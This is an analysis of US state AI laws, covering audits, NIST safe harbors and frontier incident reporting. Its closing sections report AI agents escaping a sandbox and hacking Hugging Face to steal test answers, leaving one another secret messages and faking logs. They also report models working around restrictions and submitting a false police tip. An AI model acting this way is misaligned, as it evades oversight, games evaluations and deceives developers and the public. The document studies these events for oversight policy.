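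The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that sells the developer advice could also be its auditor.

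Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises, limit their notes and forbid copies. These restrictions are understandable when a document describes how a model failed a bioweapons test, but they will make it harder for auditors to have colleagues check their conclusions.

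The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the rules. The report must also disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

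It is unclear whether officials can see more of the audit report than the public can. One clause gives them access to the report "with redactions, upon request", but another exempts from public records law any unredacted report they hold, which suggests that the drafters expected them to hold some. The legislature should settle this before 2028, because officials who see only the redacted report cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a serious failure.

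The audit covers the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-risk summaries and misleading statements, but doesn't directly cover the statutory duties to report incidents or protect whistleblowers. It also has the same weakness as the frameworks. An auditor would report Developer A for releasing a model with a 95% filter after promising 99%, but would have little to report about Developer B.

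Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits, so an auditor that reports serious failures may lose a client. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested whether this conflict of interest affected audits of polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Others got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose readings were sometimes rechecked by other inspectors. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Illinois bans tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, but it adopted none of the experiment's protections, such as random assignment and payment from a central fund.

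MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had also sought audits in California and New York, and that the 2028 date leaves time to build the necessary expertise. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026. A LegiPlex summary of New York's RAISE bill lists annual independent audits, but according to the National Law Review, the text that passed in 2025 required developers to review their own safety protocols each year. The New York legislature therefore probably removed the audit requirement before the June 2025 vote, rather than in the March 2026 amendment.

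Even without an audit, New York's 2025 text would have made outside checks easier. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The attorney general could have seen the unredacted protocol on request. The amended act's transparency section has neither rule. Illinois requires developers to keep the full audit report for the same period, which suggests that its drafters worked from New York's earlier bill or a common source.

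Illinois will also let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires comparable independent audits. A developer could not avoid the Illinois audit by following a federal law that required only disclosure.

### Do the programs become paperwork?

Critics can argue that such programs reward companies for producing documents rather than reducing risk. A developer's lawyers can write a framework with no measurable commitments, its staff can record that they followed it, and an auditor can confirm that the records are in order. None of this makes the model safer, but the developer can cite the clean audit when a legislator proposes a stricter law.

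Research on discrimination law gives this argument some support. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to civil rights law by adopting policies and grievance procedures, and that courts increasingly treated these as signs of compliance without asking whether they worked. New York City's law on hiring tools, by contrast, produced little paperwork. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that they had searched the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits the law requires and found only 18. Because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

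That escape is harder under the frontier laws, which apply to a handful of well-known companies based on computing power and revenue. There is also evidence that mandatory planning can change what companies do. Lori Bennear studied about 31,000 American manufacturing plants and reported in 2007 that those in states with mandatory pollution-prevention planning had cut their toxic releases more than other plants. The planning laws generally made plants look for ways to pollute less but did not require a specific reduction. A plant manager who has to list every use of a toxic solvent may find that some uses waste money. A frontier developer has less to gain from planning, since delaying a release to add safeguards usually costs it revenue.

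Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied diversity programs at 708 American workplaces and found in 2006 that making particular people or committees responsible diversified management more than training did. Colorado's requirement to name personnel and the Illinois audit of whether senior staff have real authority may therefore do more good than longer descriptions of risk.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and 13 co-authors, gives another reply, arguing that disclosure provides legislators with evidence for better rules later. On this view, SB 53 lets developers design their own practices because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. Several of the report's contributors know the subject well but also have a stake in it, having since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives developers'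 reports. The argument for gathering evidence is sound, but SB 53 does little to provide the verification. California's officials receive summaries and incident reports, but the statute gives them no routine way to check whether a company follows its framework.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audits could also change how developers write their frameworks, not necessarily for the better. An auditor can check a promise to block 99% of dangerous test requests but can do little with a promise to act "where appropriate". A good auditor would point out such vagueness in its published report, but a developer that wants a clean audit still has one more reason to avoid numbers. Illinois could reduce that incentive by requiring each framework to contain commitments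 specific enough to audit, while still letting the developer choose the level of safety.

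## Safe harbors tied to NIST frameworks

Legislators who want companies to manage risk can refer to an existing standard instead of writing the rules themselves. Colorado's 2024 Act refers to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, and gives companies some protection from liability for following the framework. The frontier laws also mention standards, but they give developers no protection for following them.

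NIST published the framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI. An organization that follows it decides who is responsible for AI risks, identifies the risks of each system in its setting, measures them, and deals with them in order of importance. NIST divides this work into 72 outcomes, one of which is that the organization has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. NIST warns against treating the suggested actions as a checklist and lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate.

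### Three uses of the framework in Colorado

NIST's AI RMF served first as a benchmark. As signed, Colorado's act required a deployer's risk program to be reasonable "considering" the latest version of the AI RMF, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognized framework at least as strict as the act. The attorney general could designate others. Because "considering" is a loose word, a lender could depart from NIST's guidance for a good reason, and a lender that copied it could still have an unreasonable program for its size and the data it held.

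The AI RMF also helped a deployer earn the presumption of reasonable care, but only indirectly, because the deployer had to comply with its whole section of the act, which included the risk program. The developer's section does not mention NIST. A software company that followed the AI RMF perfectly but gave lenders poor documentation would have had no presumption. A small lender exempt from the program requirement could have earned the presumption without using the framework.

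The AI RMF mattered most in the affirmative defense, where it was one of two conditions. A company that had broken the act could still defeat the attorney general's claim if it had discovered and cured the violation in one of these ways:

- through feedback that it encouraged deployers or users to give;
- through adversarial testing or red teaming, which are deliberate attempts to make a system fail;
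- through an internal review.

To qualify for the safe harbor, a company also had to be otherwise in compliance with a recognized framework. A lender that followed the NIST AI RMF but learned of its violation from a newspaper would not have qualified.

The defense was also harder to use than the benchmark because the act joined the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and" instead of listing them as alternatives, so a company relying on NIST apparently had to follow both. A company could have argued that the AI RMF alone qualified under the next clause, which accepted "another" recognized framework, but "another" most naturally means one that the act has not just named. The attorney general had the power to settle this by rule. The Colorado General Assembly's introduced version did not have this problem in its benchmark or its summary of the defense, because legislators added the ISO standard later.

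A lender that forgot to tell 400 applicants about its scoring tool would have lost the presumption, because the notice requirement was in the same section as the presumption. The presumption would not have helped against a claim about missing notices anyway, since it concerned only reasonable care. The lender could still have used the defense if its own quarterly review caught the mistake and late notices counted as a cure, but it would have had to prove every element.

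FPF, a privacy think tank, grouped both devices under "Defenses and Safe Harbors" in its summary of the bill (FPF, 2024). Both were narrow because they applied only to suits by the attorney general. Neither would have helped the lender if a rejected applicant had sued under older civil rights law.

A table of proposals published by the Colorado General Assembly included an amendment that would have made the protection much stronger. A developer that met the conditions would "be deemed to have used reasonable care", rather than receive a rebuttable presumption that it had. The attorney general could then not have used the developer's own alarming test results to show that it had not used reasonable care. Legislators instead repealed the duty and the risk program, so the benchmark and the presumption no longer applied to anything.

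### Ohio's law on data breaches

The idea of rewarding companies for following a NIST framework came from cybersecurity. Ohio enacted a law of this kind on August 3, 2018, and it took effect that November. The law gives these companies a defense that may defeat a lawsuit over a data breach, but it doesn't stop anyone from suing (Alston & Bird, 2018).

Suppose hackers steal patient records from a chain of dental clinics, and the patients sue the chain for failing to protect their data. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the chain has an affirmative defense if it maintained and complied with a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework. The list includes NIST's cybersecurity framework, several more detailed NIST publications and the ISO 27000 standards. Businesses subject to certain federal rules, such as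 those for health data, can qualify by conforming to those rules. When a listed framework is revised, businesses have a year to conform to the new version.

Ohio's statute offers a defense to negligence claims without requiring anyone to have a security program. The duty of care comes from ordinary negligence law. The defense depends on what a company did before the breach, so the company doesn't need to have discovered or cured anything, whereas Colorado's defense depended partly on what a company did after a violation.

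Ohio's law ties the right scale for a program to the size and complexity of the business, the nature and scope of its activities, the sensitivity of its information, and cost and resources. Colorado's law listed nearly the same factors in the same order. This overlap in wording doesn't prove that Colorado copied Ohio, since federal rules on data security at financial companies had used these phrases since 2002. A closer precedent for Colorado's defense is Tennessee's 2023 privacy act, which protects companies that follow NIST's privacy framework and leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

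### Texas's defense

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) bars courts from holding a defendant liable if the defendant discovers the violation through feedback, testing, following state agency guidelines, or an internal review. The internal review clause includes a condition about NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, a 2024 supplement to the AI RMF.

Law firms disagree about what that condition does. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a limit on the protection for internal reviews, so a company that finds a violation through one must also substantially comply with a recognized framework. Greenberg Traurig lists compliance with NIST's framework as a defense by itself. The grammar supports the first reading, because the condition leads directly into the words "an internal review process". The second reading would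 also have the strange result that a company could escape liability for deliberate discrimination by having good risk procedures, since the Texas ban on discrimination requires intent.

Even on the narrower reading, the clause is odd. It requires a company to discover the violation but, unlike Colorado's clause, doesn't mention curing it. It is also hard to see how a company would discover its own intent, although a head office might find that a regional team had set up a hiring tool to exclude older applicants.

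HB 149 also contains a rebuttable presumption that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but the chapter doesn't require reasonable care. An earlier Texas bill, HB 1709, included such a duty, so the presumption probably survived from that draft by accident.

| Law | What the company must do | Protection | In suits by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Follow a written program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | Affirmative defense | People harmed by a data breach |
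| Colorado 2024 Act, presumption | Comply with its section of the act and the attorney general's rules | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The attorney general |
| Colorado 2024 Act, defense | Find and cure the violation in a listed way, and otherwise comply with a recognized framework | Affirmative defense | The attorney general |
| Texas HB 149 | Find the violation in a listed way; for internal reviews, also follow a recognized framework | No liability | The attorney general |
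| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Describe how it incorporates standards | None | None |

### Citing a standard in a frontier AI framework

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a large frontier developer's frontier AI framework must cover ten subjects. The first is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, requires the developer to describe in detail how it handles the same subject. Neither law names NIST or offers developers anything in return for following its guidance.

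Citing a standard may even increase a developer's legal risk. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so if the framework says the developer follows the AI RMF and the developer then skips the measurements that NIST recommends, the attorney general could seek a penalty. A competitor that says it reviewed the national standards and found none suitable for its models has probably met the requirement without committing to follow any of them. Although companies had a reason to cite NIST in Colorado, a cautious lawyer might advise against it in California, or suggest writing that NIST's work "informs" the company's approach.

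A plausible explanation for the missing safe harbor is partly right, but it makes the omission look more inevitable than it was. According to this explanation, a safe harbor needs an open-ended duty to protect companies from, a standard precise enough to check, and a stable organization to publish that standard, and legislators writing frontier laws had none of these.

### The missing duty

A presumption of reasonable care is valuable to a company that owes that duty, because the company can't be sure in advance that it has done enough. A developer that only has to publish a document has less need for one, since it knows whether it has published. Texas's leftover presumption does little because the law no longer contains the duty it was meant to accompany. The final version of SB 1047 included a duty of reasonable care and directed developers to consider guidance from NIST and other standard-setting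 bodies. Wiener left that duty out of SB 53, so he didn't need a benchmark for meeting it.

The lack of a duty in the frontier laws explains why they have no safe harbor from their own penalties, but not why they have none from negligence suits. Ohio's legislators created a safe harbor without creating a duty, because negligence law already imposed one. Frontier developers face negligence law too, so legislators in California and New York could have offered a defense to any developer that followed a recognized standard.

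### How precise the standard is

In the AI RMF, NIST advises organizations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents a catastrophic risk until they can manage the risk sufficiently. Taken literally, this advice is stricter than SB 53, which has no such rule. A safe harbor based on full compliance with the AI RMF would therefore have given developers a legal reason to pause.

But NIST doesn't say in the framework how to recognize a catastrophic risk in a frontier model or when a developer has managed one sufficiently. Two developers might each find that their model helps a beginner with 60% of the steps in making a pathogen. One stops work, while the other records the result, adds a filter and releases the model, judging the remaining risk acceptable. Both could claim to have followed NIST's advice, and a court would have little basis for rejecting either claim.

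The *Generative AI Profile* comes somewhat closer to addressing the risks that frontier AI laws address. It lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among 12 risks and suggests actions for each, but it sets no capability threshold. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models includes more of what a frontier AI framework covers.

Ohio and Colorado tied safe harbors to NIST frameworks even though the frameworks are imprecise. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* warned in 2018 that many of the listed frameworks, including NIST's, had no standard certification process, so companies might struggle to prove that they conformed. ISO/IEC 42001 reduces this problem because outside bodies can certify a company against it. However, a certificate shows only that the company has a working management system,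 which does not establish that its model is safe to release.

Legislators can enact a safe harbor with a vague standard, but it will work badly. Because the company has to prove an affirmative defense, a careful developer can't count on it, and a careless one with extensive documentation may still persuade a jury. In lending, regulators can at least compare the documentation with actual decisions. They can't check documentation about pathogen risk that way before an attack.

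The European Union has gone further toward solving this. Its AI Act gives providers of the most powerful models an open-ended duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply, and a future European standard would give them a presumption of conformity. The code published in July 2025 has a chapter on safety and security that is much more specific than the AI RMF. A safe harbor could therefore cover catastrophic risk, but someone has to write the detailed standard first.

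### How stable the issuer is

NIST calls its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) a living document and is now revising it under orders. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. NIST still listed the revision among its tasks in slides from March 2026, and it describes a revised version as in progress on its page for the framework.

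The order would have mattered in Colorado, because the 2024 Act referred to the "latest version" of the AI RMF. One outcome in the framework concerns the diversity of the teams that manage AI risk. If NIST deleted it, a lender could drop that part of its program and still meet the benchmark, even though Colorado's legislature had not voted for the change. The order doesn't mention bias in AI systems, so NIST may keep its advice on measuring it. The three deleted subjects have little to do with weapons or loss of control, so the revision alone would hardly weaken a safe harbor for frontier developers, though a later order could.

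NIST has also changed its vocabulary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, the directive leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Six weeks later, NIST (2026) issued a draft on attacks against machine learning as a "Super Intelligence (SI)" report. Texas's statute refers to the *Generative AI Profile* by title. If NIST reissues that document under a new name, a court would probably treat it as the most recent version, and Texas accepts other recognized frameworks anyway.

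Instability is the weakest part of the explanation, because drafters know how to deal with it. Ohio's one-year grace period keeps a compliant company from falling out of compliance as soon as NIST publishes a revision. Legislators could also name a fixed edition, but they would then be relying on a text from 2023 for models that now work for hours by themselves. There is also no sign that the July 2025 order influenced SB 53. The working group's final report, which steered the bill toward disclosure, came out a month before the order.

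### Narrower protections in the frontier laws

The frontier laws contain a few protections for companies, each limited to one duty. The most elaborate concerns incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard can then comply with California's section on incidents by meeting that standard. The office must revoke the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.

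This arrangement lets a developer exchange one set of obligations for another. Suppose California designates a federal rule with a five-day deadline, and a developer that has opted into it reports an incident on day 12. The report would have met California's own 15-day limit, but the developer has violated SB 53 because it chose the federal rule. It can withdraw its declaration, but nothing in the statute suggests that withdrawing would excuse the missed deadline.

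New York's narrower version covers only the duty to report critical safety incidents, and the developer must send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. The five-day rule would probably not qualify there, because New York's own limit is 72 hours. Illinois accepts equivalent federal law for more of its duties.

Colorado's 2024 Act had a similar provision, which exempted a system to the extent that a company developed or deployed it in compliance with a federal agency's standards, if those standards were at least substantially equivalent to the act. A lender almost certainly could not have claimed this exemption by following the AI RMF. NIST is a federal agency, but it doesn't tell lenders to notify applicants or offer them appeals. The frontier laws improve on this design by having a state office decide in advance which federal standards are equivalent.

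California does not appear to have designated any federal rule by early December 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. There may be no suitable rule to designate. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, and listed incident information sharing and new resources for model developers as future work.

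That work could eventually bring NIST into the frontier laws. Because a state may designate a guidance document, voluntary NIST advice on reporting incidents could qualify. A developer that opted into it would then break state law by not following it. Guidance on how to repair a system after an attack would not be enough, because the designated document must contain reporting standards.

In California and New York, a developer can also put its transparency report inside a model card or a longer system card, but this is mainly a convenience, because the developer still hasn't complied if the card omits the model's intended uses.

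Both states' bans on misleading claims about catastrophic risk also exempt false statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a developer might rely on thorough tests by an outside laboratory when it announces that its model gives no meaningful help with pathogens. If a researcher later finds a prompt that gets around the safeguards, the announcement is probably still protected. It would not be protected if the developer had sincerely believed it but never run the tests, because the claim would not have been reasonable.

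The exception therefore introduces a limited standard of care that applies only to developers' statements. Testing a model under a recognized standard could help a developer show that its claim was reasonable. The exception doesn't excuse a missing report or a failure to follow the developer's own framework.

### Proposals to shield frontier developers from lawsuits

California considered a much broader protection in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March version as giving civil immunity for harms caused by certified AI. Pillsbury called the protection a "certification shield" and classified it as an affirmative defense.

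The bill addressed the lack of a precise standard by having the certifiers set one. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent oversight of AI, backed it. Supporters argue that private experts can update their tests faster than legislators can amend a statute, and that protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to submit to the tests. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, was interested but cautious. Its *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned lawmakers against prematurely creating expectations about what the rules should be and who should certify that companies are making a genuine effort.

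Competition among certifiers is a more serious problem. Developers would choose their own certifier, and a certificate that blocked lawsuits would be worth far more to them than an ordinary clean audit, so the certifier with the easiest tests might attract the most customers. The original bill required certifiers to be financially independent, but a certifier can be independent of each developer and still need developers as customers.

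Legislators soon reduced the protection. By May 1, the bill would give certified developers only a rebuttable presumption that they had exercised reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The Judiciary Committee had approved the bill 10 to 0.

The difference between immunity and a rebuttable presumption would matter if a developer won certification in January, learned in March that a simple prompt defeated its filter, and did nothing before an attack in May. Under immunity, the victims would lose as long as the certificate was valid, but a rebuttable presumption would let them use the developer's messages from March to show that it had been careless. The presumption also gives a certified developer a reason to keep fixing problems.

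The bill then moved further from its original purpose. A later version of the California Legislature's *SB 813* would have created a state commission to designate "independent verification organizations". The California Assembly's *SB 813*, a 2026 committee analysis, defines the bill's audits as checks of compliance with state law or assessments against an "advanced safety standard". When the legislature approved the bill, the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* described it as a framework for independent assessments. The release predates Governor Newsom's decision, so it doesn't show whether the bill became law.

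Illinois's SB 3444, from the 2026 session, would have required less of developers. It would have protected a frontier developer from liability for critical harms, such as mass deaths, if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Supporters presented it as a way to focus on serious harm and avoid a patchwork of state rules. Critics objected that it would excuse companies from paying for the disasters that frontier laws are meant to prevent. Illinois enacted a different frontier bill, SB 315, that summer.

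SB 3444 did not need a precise standard because it protected developers for publishing reports, whatever the reports contained. A developer with vague commitments would have received the same protection as one with precise commitments. The bill would also have shielded developers from liability for negligence that fell short of recklessness. A developer that omitted a safeguard required by Hand's test would be negligent, but a court might well not find it reckless.

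If legislators want a safe harbor for frontier developers, SB 813's rebuttable presumption is a better model than either form of immunity. They should tie the presumption to specific tests and safeguards, assign the certifier rather than let the developer choose one, and end the protection once a developer learns of a serious flaw and fails to act. The AI RMF could guide how a developer organizes this work, but it can't supply the tests.

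## Reporting harm to the state

A rule that depends on what a company knew about its product works only if someone else can find out what the company knew. Colorado required companies to tell the attorney general about discrimination they discovered. The frontier laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, with much shorter deadlines but for far fewer kinds of events.

### Colorado's 90-day notice

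Under the Colorado 2024 Act, a lender that discovered its scoring tool had caused algorithmic discrimination had to notify the attorney general without unreasonable delay and within 90 days. The tool's developer had 90 days to describe the risk to the attorney general and to every lender or other deployer it knew of. That period started when the developer's own testing showed that the tool had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or when a deployer sent it a credible report. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill as introduced described the lender's duty as also covering likely discrimination, but the signed text covered only discrimination that the tool had caused.

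Ninety days is a long time, but discrimination is slow to confirm. If a monthly comparison showed a sudden gap between two groups' pass rates, the lender had to check whether different repayment records explained it. The gap also had to be unlawful to count as algorithmic discrimination, so the lender had to reach a legal conclusion before it owed a notice. The notice would then have been close to an admission, sent to the official who could sue, so a cautious lender had a reason to investigate slowly. The software company had less room to delay because it had to report likely discrimination as well as confirmed discrimination.

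The Colorado 2026 Act drops both notices. No company ever had to file one, and from 2027 the attorney general will have to learn about biased tools from complaints, journalists or investigations.

### Deadlines and recipients in the frontier laws

All three frontier laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue.

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
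|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024 Act | Discovery of discrimination; for developers, also likely discrimination or a credible deployer report | 90 days | Attorney general; developers also told known deployers | Company could omit trade secrets |
| SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records law |
| RAISE Act | Determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public records law |
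| Illinois Act | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Exempt from public records law |
| All three frontier laws, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovery of that risk | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | No separate exemption |

Suppose an engineer finds logs on Monday morning that give good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and the company confirms it on Friday. In Illinois the report is due on Thursday morning. Thursday is also the better reading of the New York State Senate's text, which allows 72 hours from the determination "or" from learning the facts. A developer might argue that the "or" lets it wait until the following Monday, but then the deadline based on learning the facts would have almost no effect. In California the 15-day period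 could start on Monday or Friday, because SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, take California's rule to cover only definite knowledge, which points to Friday.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises companies to plan around Illinois's 24-hour reporting window as the most demanding. California and New York have the same window. A developer may be able to follow an approved federal reporting rule instead of the state's.

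The report can be very short. In California it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions that such a report could leave open, including how long the developer took to notice the event, whether it had seen similar ones before, and how hard the model's restrictions were to escape. The paper recommends giving agencies the power to investigate.

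### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, it is any of these:

- unauthorized access to, modification of, or removal of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury;
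- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a developer's best unreleased model, the developer does not have to report the theft, because nobody has been hurt. If the thieves use the model a year later to disable a hospital and a patient is injured, even slightly, the theft becomes reportable. The difficulty is the timing rather than the amount of harm required, because the state has lost a year in which it could have warned hospitals.

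Harm from a catastrophic risk has a far higher threshold. On the natural reading, the risk materializes only when a single incident causes more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. Arnold and Llerena point out that the government would already know about nearly any such event. A report could still reveal that a model was involved. New York's law also excludes falls in share value from property damage, so a cyberattack that reduces a company's market value by $3 billion but costs $200 million to repair wouldn't meet the damage threshold.

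A developer must report losing control of a model if it injures even one person, but not if it causes $900 million in damage and no injuries. The laws don't define loss of control. An agent that keeps going after being told to stop is clearly out of control, but it's less clear whether that is true of one that does something unwanted but stops when told.

Only the deception category requires no harm, and it has several conditions. The model must deceive its developer, so lying to a customer isn't enough. The deception must also be meant to get around controls or monitoring. If a developer tests whether the model will disable its own monitoring and the model does, the developer doesn't have to report it. Finally, the behavior must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, but the laws don't define the baseline. If the baseline is what the developer already knew, a second incident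 of the same type might not be reportable, since it reveals little new.

These definitions also weaken the 24-hour rule, which applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and takes over a hospital's ventilation system, but nobody has been hurt yet. Unless the agent deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes, the developer has no duty under these laws to notify anyone, even though patients may die within hours.

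New York's 2025 text had a wider trigger for reporting. According to Levi and colleagues, a "safety incident" included unauthorized access, misuse of a model and critical failures of control. Theft of weights counted even without any injury, provided that it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The March 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

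Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. They must do this even if no incident has occurred, so officials could learn about a dangerous ability before the model hurts anyone or goes on sale.

The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that makes none has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules can reward companies for assessing less. Developers must also follow a framework that covers internal use, which weakens this incentive somewhat, but they can still plan infrequent or shallow assessments.

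California requires its Office of Emergency Services to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the clause that permits this doesn't mention the summaries. The Illinois General Assembly left the same gap. New York expressly lets its office send summaries to other government bodies. New York's rule is better because a summary might reveal that an unreleased model can break into widely used software, and federal cybersecurity officials could do more about that than a state emergency agency.

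### The Hugging Face breach

The definition had its first serious test in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. KQED reported that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped the sandbox, and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

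Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so Arnold and Llerena considered only the deception category. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but had no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide anything. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking inside the sandbox, not an attack on a real company, so the exclusion for evaluations probably didn't apply. Their greatest doubt was whether the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and they concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

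California's officials reached a firmer conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Later that month, the research nonprofit METR published an investigation showing that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

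Faked logs are strong evidence of deception against the developer, so the case depends mostly on the final condition, an increase in catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had together escaped a sandbox and carried out a real cyberattack without human direction, and the statute lists both evading control and unsupervised cyberattacks as routes to catastrophe. A developer could argue that stealing test answers is very far from causing mass injury. Snow's answer may still be correct, but the METR findings make it less secure than it was on August 10.

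### Two events in the autumn

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the pause that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Only California's reporting duty was in force at the time. If nobody was hurt, only the deception category could apply, and whether it did depends on how the model got and used its access. Using a connection that an engineer had left open, without hiding the fact, would not be deception, but disguising traffic or altering a log so that OpenAI's monitors would miss it probably would be.

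Whether the exclusion applies depends on what OpenAI was doing with the model. It wouldn't cover an ordinary training run, which is not an evaluation, but it would probably cover a test of whether the model would secretly escape its restrictions. OpenAI would also need to establish what the model could have done with limited access. The ability to read public web pages suggests little additional risk, while the ability to copy its own weights to an outside server would suggest a great deal. The pause shows that OpenAI took the event seriously, but a company can sensibly stop work over an event that the law doesn't require it to report.

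The second case involves many smaller events. On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these events, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one event in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam.

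The false tip was meant to deceive the police, so it would count only if the model had also deceived Anthropic to get around its controls or monitoring. Working around a restriction isn't necessarily deceptive either, since a model can do it without hiding it from its developer. In an assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. If the transcripts of the October cases show the same, the deception category doesn't cover them. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so someone would also have to establish whether its training exceeded 10^26 operations. If it didn't, SB 53 encourages a report but doesn't require one.

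Philadelphia's police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip. Such a delay would not by itself violate SB 53, even for a qualifying incident, because the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. A developer with poor monitoring may discover its incidents late and still report every one on time. New York's and Illinois's deadlines have the same weakness, since they start only once a developer learns the relevant facts.

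### What the public can see

As of early December 2026, no public record showed whether any developer had filed an incident report in California. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can submit incident reports and developers can submit internal-use summaries, but the page gives no figures. Before the law took effect, CalMatters (2025) noted that nobody could get the reports' contents through records requests.

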